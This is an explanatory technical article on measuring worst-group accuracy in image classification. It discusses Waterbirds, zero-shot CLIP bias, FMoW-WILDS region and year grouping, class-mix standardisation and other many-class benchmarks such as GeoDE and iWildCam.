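# Measuring and Improving Worst-Group Accuracy in Many-Class Classification, with and without Training

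## What worst-group accuracy measures

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is a score for classifiers, which are programs that sort images or other inputs into a fixed list of classes. To compute it, an evaluator splits the test examples into groups, measures the accuracy within each group and reports the lowest result. Average accuracy, the more familiar score, pools all the examples, so it can stay high even when a model fails on most images from one region, period or kind of background. In a well-known medical case described in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), pneumonia detectors relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

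In a hypothetical example, a model labels photographs as "cow" or "camel". The test set has 1,000 photographs, mostly of cows on grass and camels on sand.

| Test photographs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 480 | 470 | 97.9% |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 6 | 30.0% |
| Camel on grass | 30 | 21 | 70.0% |
| Camel on sand | 470 | 456 | 97.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 953 | 95.3% |

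Average accuracy is 953 out of 1,000, or 95.3%. Worst-group accuracy is 30.0%, the accuracy for cows on sand. The gap, average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, is 65.3 percentage points. Cows on sand make up only 2% of the test set, so if the model got every one of them wrong, the average would still be 94.7%.

The problem appears only in groups defined by both class and background. The model gets 95.2% of cows and 95.4% of camels right when the test set is split by class alone, and 96.3% of images on grass and 94.3% of images on sand when it is split by background alone.

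### Groups and the formula

A spurious attribute is a property of an example, such as background, region or year, that should not decide its class but may influence the model's prediction. A group is a set of test examples that share an attribute value, or both a class and an attribute value. Most research uses class-attribute pairs, as in the table above. With K classes and M attribute values, there are K × M such groups, and each further attribute multiplies that count by its number of values. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses the UrbanCars benchmark, which has eight groups because it combines two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of accompanying object.

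Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model predicts for example $x$, $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups and $D_g$ for the test examples in group $g$. Then

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction matches the true class $y$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts correct predictions and the fraction is the group's accuracy.

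Average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set, so it can change with those shares even when the model stays the same. With equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, for example, the cow-and-camel model would average 73.7%. The average can't fall below the lowest group accuracy, so WGA is the accuracy a user can count on for any mix of these groups. This guarantee covers only new mixtures of the same groups, so it doesn't apply to a photograph of a cow on snow.

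### Waterbirds and the habit of reporting the worst group

Many of the field's habits go back to one small dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classes are waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) and landbird (all other birds), and the background is the spurious attribute. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the training counts by group, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the test counts.

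| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to estimate their accuracy reliably. To keep the average comparable with the training data, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. With these weights, misclassifying every waterbird on land lowers the average by 1.2 points.

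The paper first tested ordinary training, which minimises average loss over the training set. On Waterbirds, this gave 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy (WGA). On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is hair colour and the attribute is gender, it gave 94.8% and 41.1%. The same models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, so the failure appeared only in per-group accuracy on new images. The paper proposed Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), a training method that minimises the loss of the currently worst group, and WGA was the natural score for it.

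Sagawa and colleagues credit earlier versions of Group DRO from 2018 and 2019, although Ye and colleagues call it "the very first work" among methods that change the training objective in their survey. Later papers commonly adopt the scoring from Sagawa and colleagues' paper, reporting worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap, often on the same two image datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, contains some wrong labels, as LaBonte and colleagues point out, but they follow the standard practice of reporting results on the uncorrected version.

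### Zero-shot classification

Unlike ordinary training and Group DRO, zero-shot classification needs no labelled images of the task. It uses a model such as CLIP, which learned from a very large collection of image-text pairs to predict whether a text belongs with an image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) turned that ability into a classifier as follows.

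The model's image encoder converts the image $x$ into a vector, its embedding $\phi_I(x)$. The user writes one text prompt $t_k$ for each class, for example "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder converts each prompt into an embedding $\phi_T(t_k)$ in the same space. The inner product of the image embedding with each text embedding gives one score per class. The highest score decides:

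$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k}\ \langle \phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_k)\rangle.$$

Radford and colleagues scale every embedding to length one, so the inner product is a cosine similarity. They also rescale the scores and turn them into probabilities, but this does not change which class ranks first.

This is a linear classifier, like the last layer of many trained networks. If $h$ is the image embedding and the columns of a matrix $W$ are the text embeddings, the scores are $W^\top h$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) starts its analysis from this equivalence. The columns of $W$ are determined by the wording of the prompts instead of by labelled images, as they would be in a trained classifier, so rewording a prompt changes the classifier.

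With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of $\langle h, w_{\text{water}}-w_{\text{land}}\rangle$, where $w_{\text{water}}$ and $w_{\text{land}}$ are the prompt embeddings. Their difference is a single direction in the embedding space, and anything in the picture that shifts $h$ along it changes the score, whether it is the shape of a beak or a lake.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) writes the image embedding as the sum of an object part, a background part, a part for the interaction of the two, and a remainder. Each class score is an inner product with this embedding, so it splits into the same four parts. Suppose an image shows a waterbird in a forest. With invented numbers, and ignoring the last two parts, the bird adds 0.17 to the "waterbird" score and 0.14 to the "landbird" score, while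 the forest adds 0.06 and 0.11. The totals are 0.23 and 0.25, so the model predicts "landbird" even though the bird itself fits "waterbird" better.

Peng and colleagues attribute the forest's effect on a bird's score to CLIP's training, which raises the similarity between a scene and the names of the objects that often appear in it. Measurements on Waterbirds fit this explanation. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed the distance between the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" and each group's image embeddings, adjusting for how widely those embeddings are spread. Landbirds on water were closer to the prompt than waterbirds on land were.

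### What plain CLIP scores on Waterbirds

Lu and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, one of the larger original CLIP models, with the two prompts above and no correction. Average accuracy was 83.72% and worst-group accuracy was 31.93%, a gap of 51.79 points. In its worst group, the model was wrong about two times in three, whereas guessing between two classes would be wrong about half the time.

A smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, scored 68.48% on average and 41.37% in its worst group in the same tests. Choosing between the two by average accuracy would favor ViT-L/14 by 15 points, even though its worst-group score is lower. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models of this type and also found that overall accuracy was an unreliable guide to worst-group accuracy. Three of the models scored between 83% and 85% on the general-purpose ImageNet benchmark, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars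 were 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. Model size had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score, compared with 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy. On CelebA, which has a single spurious attribute, the correlation was 0.48, so size is sometimes informative but is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy in each group.

*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports 90.41% average accuracy and 35.67% worst-group accuracy for an uncorrected CLIP vision transformer. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports all four group accuracies for an uncorrected CLIP model: 94.8% for landbirds on land, 92.0% for waterbirds on water, 53.4% for landbirds on water and 50.7% for waterbirds on land. The model does badly on both mismatched groups, so it is not simply biased towards one class.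 Different model weights or prompts could explain why the two papers' figures differ, but the weighting of the average alone can produce larger differences. The four accuracies average 92.1% when weighted by training-set shares and 73.5% when weighted by test counts, so the gap between the average and WGA is either 41.4 or 22.8 points for the same predictions. WGA is 50.7% either way, so it makes sense to compare papers on WGA first and to check the weighting before comparing anything else.

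### From two classes to 62

FMoW-WILDS is a satellite-image benchmark with 62 land-use classes and five world regions. Unlike in Waterbirds, the correct class must outscore 61 others, and some classes are very similar, such as airport, airport hangar, airport terminal, runway and helipad. A model can make an error because the background raises a wrong class's score too far, or because it confuses similar classes with no spurious attribute involved. Random guessing gets 1.6%, so a worst-group accuracy of 32%, a clear failure on Waterbirds, would be about twenty times chance.

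Groups also become more numerous and smaller. Pairing 62 classes with five regions gives up to 310 groups, compared with four in Waterbirds. Spreading the 5,794 Waterbirds test images evenly over 310 groups would put about 19 in each, so a single image would change a group's accuracy by more than five percentage points. Pooling the classes and scoring each region as a whole avoids such small groups, but a pooled group can have high accuracy even when the model fails on one class within it, as the cow-and-camel table shows.

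The attribute may also relate differently to the class. In the Waterbirds training set, 98% of the images with a land background show landbirds, so the background nearly determines the class. With five regions and 62 classes, region is much less informative, because even if every class occurred in only one region, knowing the region would leave about twelve candidates on average. Sarridis and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that correlates with the class in the training data without causing it, and region may meet that definition only weakly. Accuracy can be low in a region because its buildings and roads look unlike those in the model's training images, or because it has more than its share of the hard classes. Removing the direction for "Africa" or "Asia" from an embedding solves neither problem.

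## Defining groups by region, year and class

An evaluator has to choose groups carefully to tell whether unfamiliar images or hard classes cause a region's low accuracy. FMoW-WILDS allows several groupings, since every image comes with a class, a region, a year and map coordinates.

| Groups | Number in the test set | What they can show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 5 | Low overall accuracy in one region | A failing class within a region |
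| Class and region | Up to 310 | A class the model recognises in Europe but not in Africa | Whether the failure is recent |
| Region and year | 10 | A region where accuracy falls over time | A failing class within a region |
| Class, region and year | Up to 620 | A class that has become harder in one region | Failures in groups with very few images |
| Country | Depends on the cut-off for size | Differences within a continent | Countries below the cut-off |

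*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark and scores it by region alone. The images span 16 years, which makes 80 region-year combinations, but the 22,108 test images come only from 2016 and 2017. The test set averages roughly 4,400 images per region, 71 per class-region group and 36 per class-region-year group, though the actual group sizes are very uneven.

Grouping images by both region and year can reveal a drop in accuracy that neither grouping shows alone. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on photographs from 2002 to 2013. On held-out images from those years, it scored 69.1% in Africa, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On the later test images, it scored 32.3% in Africa and between 55.4% and 59.1% in the other four regions. Grouping the older data by region alone would have placed Africa among the two best regions, and grouping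 by year alone would have shown only a fall in average accuracy from 59.7% to 53.0%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that worst-region accuracy on the later test set reflects changes in both period and region.

Listing every combination soon becomes unwieldy. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid the list altogether. The evaluator picks a set of attributes $Z$ and a minimum group size $\alpha$, say 10% of the data. A second model then learns to predict the classifier's loss from $Z$, which gives an expected loss $\mu(Z)$ for each combination of attributes. The score is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst 10% of the data:

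$$W_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\mu(Z)\mid \mu(Z)\ge q_{1-\alpha}\right],$$

where $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the loss that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data exceeds. (The formula assumes no ties at that cut-off.)

On FMoW-WILDS, Li and colleagues first computed this score with region and year as the attributes. Adding the class raised the worst-case loss sharply, because some classes are much harder than others. The score also identified models that stayed more accurate on later images. On the older images, a ResNet-18 had 48% accuracy, and a CLIP model made by averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights had 47%. On the worst tenth, the ResNet-18 had a loss of 5.05 and the CLIP model 3.47. On images from 2016 onwards, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 40% and the CLIP model's was 45%. One drawback is that the score uses loss instead of accuracy, so a confident mistake raises it more than a less confident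 one.

### When the formula and the score use different groups

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that research on spurious correlations usually defines groups by attribute and class together. Groups defined by class alone are studied in the separate literature on class imbalance. Defining groups by an attribute alone, such as a demographic category, makes the task a fairness problem, in which the goal is to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

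Papers on zero-shot correction often define groups as class-attribute pairs in their formulas but score FMoW by region. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, for instance, define groups as class-attribute pairs, which would give 310 groups on FMoW. They report 18.06% worst-group accuracy and 26.02% average accuracy for uncorrected CLIP. Those figures make sense for five regions. For 310 groups, they would mean that CLIP averaged 26% yet reached at least 18% on every class in every region, which is hard to believe when so many of the classes are easy to confuse.

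The mismatch affects the correction method as well as the score. The method uses reference images for each class-attribute pair, 50 per pair on FMoW. Africa has about 1,600 training images, an average of 26 per class, so many of its class-region groups have fewer than 50.

Worst-group accuracy over class-region groups can never be higher than worst-region accuracy on the same predictions, because a region's accuracy is an average over its classes. The two should therefore not share a column in a comparison. Papers may also differ in how they treat the small "Other" category, which holds images outside the five regions. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) follows the official practice of leaving it out of worst-region accuracy. It also leaves it out of the mean over regions, which gives each region equal weight, but keeps it in overall accuracy. For the classifier of Koh and colleagues, the five later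 regional scores average 51.6%, compared with 53.0% over all images.

### How the class mix changes a region's accuracy

Suppose region $r$ has $n_r$ test images, of which $n_{k,r}$ belong to class $k$, and the model gets a fraction $a_{k,r}$ of those right. Adding up the correct predictions and dividing by the number of images gives the region's accuracy:

$$A_r=\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_k n_{k,r}\,a_{k,r}=\sum_k \pi_{k\mid r}\,a_{k,r}.$$

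Here $\pi_{k\mid r}=n_{k,r}/n_r$ is the share of class $k$ in region $r$. Two regions can therefore differ in accuracy because the model recognises the same classes less well in one of them, or because their class shares differ.

In a hypothetical example with two classes, a model correctly classifies 60% of airports and 20% of houses in both the north and the south.

| Region | Airports | Houses | Accuracy on its own mix | Accuracy on a 50/50 mix |
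|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 75% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| South | 25% | 75% | 30% | 40% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix. In the north the sum is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, and in the south it is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

The last column standardises the scores. The evaluator chooses one set of class shares $w_k$, applies it to every region and computes

$$A_r^{\text{std}}=\sum_k w_k\,a_{k,r}.$$

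The gap vanishes here whatever shares the evaluator picks. Now suppose the model is worse at recognising things in the south, with an accuracy of 50% on airports and 10% on houses. Overall southern accuracy drops to 20%, and the raw gap becomes 30 points. Standardisation reduces the gap to 10 points, which is the difference in recognition. The other 20 points come from the mix of classes.

In practice, a model may do worse in one region on some classes and better on others, so the class mix can determine which region scores higher. Suppose the north scored 60% on airports and 20% on houses, while the south scored 50% and 40%. The south would lead by 45% to 40% on an even mix, but the north would lead by 50% to 47.5% if 75% of the images were airports. The evaluator should therefore fix a common mix before seeing the results. Equal weights give the model's accuracy on a typical class, whereas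 the class shares of the whole test set give its accuracy on a typical image.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the same idea more generally. In its example, a model trained in West Virginia scores 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method compares average loss on a shared distribution of inputs to split the drop into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and labels. The shared distribution can contain only inputs that occur in both places.

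Similarly, comparing regions on a common class mix requires every class in the mix to occur in every region. If Africa has no test images of some class, its accuracy on that class is unknown, and the evaluator must either drop the class for all regions or leave Africa out of the comparison for that class. This problem is severe in wildlife photographs. *Chaos Is a LADDER* notes that many small camera locations in the iWildCam benchmark have only some of its 182 species. Standardised scores can also be noisy, because equal weighting gives a class with three African images the same influence as one with 300.

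Raw accuracy still matters alongside standardised accuracy, because someone who maps land use in the south will still get only 30% of images right. Standardised accuracy changes the remedy, which in this case is to improve accuracy on houses everywhere. Equal raw accuracy is generally not a sensible target. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model with the best achievable performance in every subgroup will usually score differently across them, because the best achievable score depends on each subgroup's data.

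There is good evidence that class mix matters in FMoW-WILDS. Koh and colleagues found far more single-unit housing and far fewer recreational facilities in Africa than elsewhere, and suggest that this may explain part of the low African score. They found no similarly large change between the earlier and later images as a whole. But when Li and colleagues counted African images separately, they found many single-unit and multi-unit residential images in the 2016–2018 data that had not been there before. The two findings are compatible because Africa contributes so few images that a large change there barely affects the overall class mix.

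It is harder to say how much of the 37-point fall in Africa comes from this change in class mix. When Koh and colleagues replaced half the training images with later ones in another experiment, worst-region accuracy on the later test set rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so more recent data can prevent much of the loss. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of class mix, because a model trained on recent images learns both what new buildings look like and how common each class has become. Separating the two effects would require accuracy by class within Africa for both periods.

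### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Subpopulation shift means that the proportions of groups differ between training and use. Yang and colleagues divide it into four basic kinds, starting from the assumption that an image $x$ consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which indicate its class, and attributes $a$, which do not. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

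The first factor is the evidence from the core features, such as the shape of a runway, and the framework assumes it stays the same between training and testing. The middle factor is above 1 when an attribute is more common with class $y$ than overall. The last factor is the frequency of the class. Distortions in the middle and last factors produce the four kinds of shift.

| Kind of shift | What happens in the training data | Region in FMoW-WILDS | Year in FMoW-WILDS |
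|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a class, but no longer does so in the test data | Partly, where a region's class mix changes | Possible between early and late training years, but test years are new |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | Yes | Possible among the training years |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are much rarer than others | Can cause regional gaps through the class mix | Can cause gaps between years in the same way |
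| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value is missing, but occurs in the test data | No, all five regions occur in every split | Yes, the test years come after the training years |

Region is therefore mainly a case of attribute imbalance. Europe has about 45% of the training images, while Africa and Oceania have about 2% each. But rarity alone can't explain the differences in accuracy between regions, since Koh and colleagues' classifier scored higher in Oceania than in any other region on the later test set. They suggest this is because Oceania's infrastructure is more similar to that of regions with plenty of data.

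Whether region is also a spurious attribute in Yang and colleagues' sense depends on the test data. If houses are unusually common in African images in both the training and test data, a model that favours "house" for those images is using a correlation that still holds. This may raise its accuracy for the region while lowering it for the rarer African classes, and only a score over class-region groups would show that drop. The background in Waterbirds is a much clearer case, because the dataset's creators deliberately removed the link between bird and background from the test set.

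Yang and colleagues measure the shifts with three simple statistics. Two need only a table of training counts by class and attribute, and the third also needs the counts for the test set. For spurious correlation they use normalised mutual information,

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $I(A;Y)$ measures how much the attribute tells about the class and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly values are spread. The result is 0 when attribute and class are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The Waterbirds training counts give 0.67. With 62 equally common classes and five equally common regions, the highest possible value is only 0.56, even if every class occurs in a single region. A low value on FMoW should be read against that ceiling, and the same statistic computed on the test set shows whether the link persists.

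Normalised entropy measures imbalance. It is the entropy divided by its highest possible value, so 1 means perfectly even. For the regional shares in the FMoW-WILDS training set, it is about 0.75. The maximum counts only the categories that occur, so a region with ten equally common classes and 52 missing ones would score 1 for class balance. Missing groups therefore need a separate check. For attribute generalisation, Yang and colleagues check whether the test set contains any group that is absent from training. Empty groups arise easily when there are many classes. For example, NICO++, one of their 12 datasets, has 60 classes and six attribute values. Its largest class-attribute group has 811 training images and its smallest has none.

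Counts show that a shift exists but not that it caused the errors. To investigate the cause, the evaluator can look at which mistakes the model makes. If the model has learned a spurious link between Africa and houses, its wrong answers for African images should be "house" disproportionately often. Scarcity of African data should lower accuracy there across many classes, and class imbalance should lower accuracy on the same rare classes in every region. These patterns can overlap, but they are a better guide to the remedy than the regional score alone. Identifying the cause matters because, in Yang and colleagues' training experiments, existing methods helped with spurious correlation and class imbalance but not with the other two types of shift.

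Zero-shot CLIP was trained on a huge collection of image-text pairs, so the FMoW training counts are a poor guide to the data it learned from. The evaluator can still standardise the class mix and examine the errors, because both need only labelled test images.

### Countries and neighbourhoods instead of continents

Five regions divide the world coarsely; Asia, for example, includes both Japan and Yemen. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) therefore regroups FMoW-WILDS by country. It keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images and the years 2016 and 2017, which leaves 152,196 images. The cut-off ensures enough data and class coverage to train a model for each country, but it also removes the countries with little data, where a worst-group score might be most needed. Pairing even these 25 countries with the 62 classes would give up to 1,550 groups.

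They aim to predict how badly a model trained on one country will do on another. For each pair of countries, they train one model on the source and one on the target, test both on the target's images, and measure the relative difference in accuracy. Since both models are tested on the same images, the target's class mix can't by itself create a gap between them, although a different class mix in the source country's training data still can.

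Zhang and colleagues compare this loss with several distances between countries. They compute each one by optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. On FMoW-WILDS, physical distance correlated only weakly with the loss, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.24. Distance between image embeddings reached 0.46. The highest correlation, 0.65, came from using location embeddings from GeoCLIP, a model trained to match photographs with coordinates. Neighbouring countries can evidently differ considerably in ways that affect a classifier, so a continent may not be a natural group.

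*GEOBS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses circular neighbourhoods around points instead of political or continental borders. This responds to the modifiable areal unit problem, a long-standing difficulty in geography in which results for areas can change when their boundaries change. The method divides each neighbourhood into squares, rings or sectors. It then compares the share of correct predictions in each patch with the share in the whole neighbourhood, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A neighbourhood's score is the average divergence over its patches, weighted by their number of images, and the global score is the average over neighbourhoods.

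For example, a neighbourhood with 70% accuracy might consist of two halves with 90% and 50%. The divergences are 0.154 and 0.082, so the score is their average, 0.118. If both halves had 70%, the score would be zero. Squares show differences between small areas, rings show changes with distance from the centre, and sectors show differences by direction. In one test on the original FMoW images, the neighbourhoods had a radius of about 320 kilometres and the squares were about 64 kilometres wide.

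Wang and colleagues found no strong correlation between these scores and accuracy. On a version of FMoW with Sentinel satellite images, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, got only 5.7% of images right but scored 3.8 for squares. CROMA, a fine-tuned satellite-image model, got 52.7% right and scored 61.5, which counts as far more biased. A model that fails almost everywhere can look geographically fair, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

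The global score also leaves out neighbourhoods where every prediction is right or every prediction is wrong, because they can make the calculation unstable. The score would therefore miss an area of total failure, whereas worst-group accuracy would be 0% if that area formed its own group. The method also records only whether each prediction is correct, so a neighbourhood full of houses can look biased when the model classifies houses poorly everywhere. Even with finer geography, areas still need to be compared class by class.

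## Choosing a benchmark with many classes

A comparison by area and class needs labelled images of every class in every area, and few benchmarks with dozens of classes have enough. The benchmark also determines which attribute an evaluator can study (region, income, background or year) and usually which score they report.

### What FMoW-WILDS contains

FMoW-WILDS comes from Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. Koh and colleagues took the 523,846 ordinary colour images, shrank each to 224 by 224 pixels and divided some of them into five splits. The model classifies each image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping mall, road bridge or educational institution. Each image is also labelled by region (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania).

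| Split | Years | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2012 | 76,863 |
| Early validation | 2002–2012 | 11,483 |
| Early test | 2002–2012 | 11,327 |
| Later validation | 2013–2015 | 19,915 |
| Later test | 2016–2017 | 22,108 |

Koh and colleagues write the three periods as 2002–2013, 2013–2016 and 2016–2018. Each range excludes its final year, so the periods don't overlap. The yearly counts in *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) confirm this for the validation and test sets.

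Training, validation and test images come from different places, so a model can't score well by memorising a site. But the same site can appear several times within a split, because the original task gave the model a series of images of each place and Koh and colleagues made each image a separate example. *Hydra* (2018), an entry to the original competition, reports 363,572 training images of 83,412 distinct sites, or more than four per site. If the test images repeat sites at a similar rate, a thousand of them may show only a few hundred places.

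Pouget and colleagues also trained the same type of network with the same settings as Koh and colleagues, and reported its accuracy by region, averaged over three training runs.

| Region | Later validation images | Accuracy | Later test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 803 | 50.7% | 2,593 | 33.5% |
| Americas | 6,562 | 58.0% | 8,024 | 56.2% |
| Asia | 4,121 | 56.3% | 4,963 | 55.7% |
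| Europe | 7,732 | 63.3% | 5,858 | 56.4% |
| Oceania | 693 | 66.4% | 666 | 59.6% |

In both sets, the regional counts add up to four less than the total, so the "Other" category is tiny and leaving it out barely changes the average.

The official score is worst-region accuracy on the later test set, reported next to average accuracy. Africa is nearly always the worst region. It was for Koh and colleagues, for Pouget and colleagues, and for most of the models tested in *Accuracy on the Line*. The exception is the early test set, where Africa scored well, but that set has few African images. Subtracting the remaining three regions from its total leaves 432 images for Africa, Oceania and "Other" together.

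Accuracy on African images fell by 17 points between the later validation set and the later test set, while no other region lost more than seven. Worst-region accuracy on the validation set therefore predicts the final score poorly, and using it to choose between models means relying on 803 images.

Africa's share of the data also grows, from about 2% of the training images to 4% of the later validation set and 12% of the later test set. This lowers average accuracy even if no region gets harder. If the later test set had the validation set's regional shares, Pouget and colleagues' network would have averaged 55.4% on it instead of 53.6%. So the change in regional mix accounts for nearly two points of the six-point fall in average accuracy from the validation set to the test set.

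The main weakness of FMoW-WILDS is that nobody controlled what changes between regions or periods. Buildings, class mix and satellite equipment can all change together. Koh and colleagues checked whether a new satellite sensor that came into use in 2014 could explain the loss of accuracy, and found a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop. Some annotations are also inaccurate, as *Hydra* shows with examples, and shrinking an image that was thousands of pixels wide can remove the detail that separates two similar classes.

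### Checking which FMoW-WILDS a paper used

FMoW-WILDS has 62 classes, its 76,863 training images all predate 2013, and every split contains all five regions, but later papers sometimes describe it wrongly. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning CLIP, says that the benchmark spans 62 countries between 2014 and 2017, with over 340,000 training images from 45 countries and about 72,000 test images from 17 others. Readers who trusted this description would think that the test measures performance in unseen countries.

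The inflated count may come from the original collection, which has 363,572 training images, close to the figure in the paper. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives a similar number, 362,538. *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) gives the correct total for the five splits, 141,696.

Some papers deliberately select different images. The country-level version by Zhang and colleagues is larger than all five official splits combined, so it must include images that Koh and colleagues left out. Its scores don't belong in a table with scores from the official splits. The quickest way to check whether a paper uses the official test set is to see whether its test set has 22,108 images.

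### Alternatives to satellite images

Other many-class benchmarks cover different attributes, and several of them use a score other than worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | Classes | Attribute values | Groups | Usual score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 42 in the version below | Four regions; household income | Region or income band | Worst-group accuracy | Region and income are hard to separate |
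| GeoDE | 40 | Six regions | Region, or class and region | Accuracy by region | Large differences within each region |
| iWildCam | 182 | 323 cameras | Camera | Macro F1 | Some cameras have almost no images |
| FACET | 52 | Perceived gender presentation, age, skin tone and others | Class and attribute | Difference in recall between groups | Attribute labels are annotators' judgements |
| NICO++ | 60 | Six contexts | Class and context | Worst-group accuracy | Tiny groups and overlapping contexts |
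| Wild-Time | 2 to 172, depending on the dataset | Years or blocks of years | Period | Average and worst-period accuracy | Class mix can change over time |

**Household objects.** Dollar Street contains photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, along with each home's region, country and monthly income. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) turns it into a 42-class task by keeping only the classes that occur in every region, so that regions can be compared on the same classes. However, this filter drops objects found in only some regions, and models may be least accurate on those.

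Because average income differs so much between regions, a low score for African homes on Dollar Street could reflect either poverty or geography. An evaluator can compare homes with similar incomes in different regions, but this makes the groups much smaller.

*GeoDE* (2023) has about 62,000 photographs that people took for the dataset, rather than images from the web. An even split over its 40 classes and six regions would give about 258 photographs per class-region group, compared with an average of 71 in the FMoW-WILDS test set. These larger groups make GeoDE a good choice for finding a class that a model recognises less well in one region.

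Sample images in the *GeoDE* paper show why this can happen. The stoves from Africa and East Asia have one, two or four burners, and the spices come in packets or bottles. A model trained mostly on four-burner stoves could fail on the smaller ones without using any spurious attribute. The samples also vary within a region. European waste containers, for instance, come in very different sizes, so a regional average can hide a failure on one type of object.

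**Wildlife.** iWildCam consists of 203,029 photographs from motion-activated cameras. Of its 182 classes, 181 are animal species and one is for empty images, which make up about a third of the data. Koh and colleagues put 243 cameras in the training set, 32 in the main validation set and 48 in the main test set. No camera is in more than one of these sets, so the benchmark tests whether a model works at a new site, whereas all five FMoW-WILDS regions are present in training.

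The official score is macro F1. For each class $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of the model's "$k$" predictions that are correct, and recall $R_k$ is the share of images of class $k$ that the model finds. The score combines the two and averages over the $K$ classes present in the test set:

$$\text{macro F1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}.$$

Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because it weights rare species as heavily as common ones, and rare species are often the most important to monitor. But it doesn't measure worst-group performance. It pools all the cameras, which can hide a failure at one of them, and it averages over classes instead of taking the minimum. If a model's F1 scores on two species are 90% and 10%, their average is 50%, even though the model is almost useless for the second species.

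Taking the lowest accuracy over cameras would not work well either. Cameras have between one and 8,494 images, and accuracy on a camera with a single image can only be 0% or 100%. *Chaos Is a LADDER* calls the worst-camera score "extremely brittle" and instead averages accuracy over the 35 test cameras with at least 50 images, which is more stable but is again a mean.

The choice of score can also change which method ranks first. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, the paper's own method had the highest accuracy, 61.7%, with a macro F1 of 11.6%. Another method, ARM-CML, had 54.1% accuracy but the highest macro F1, 14.7%.

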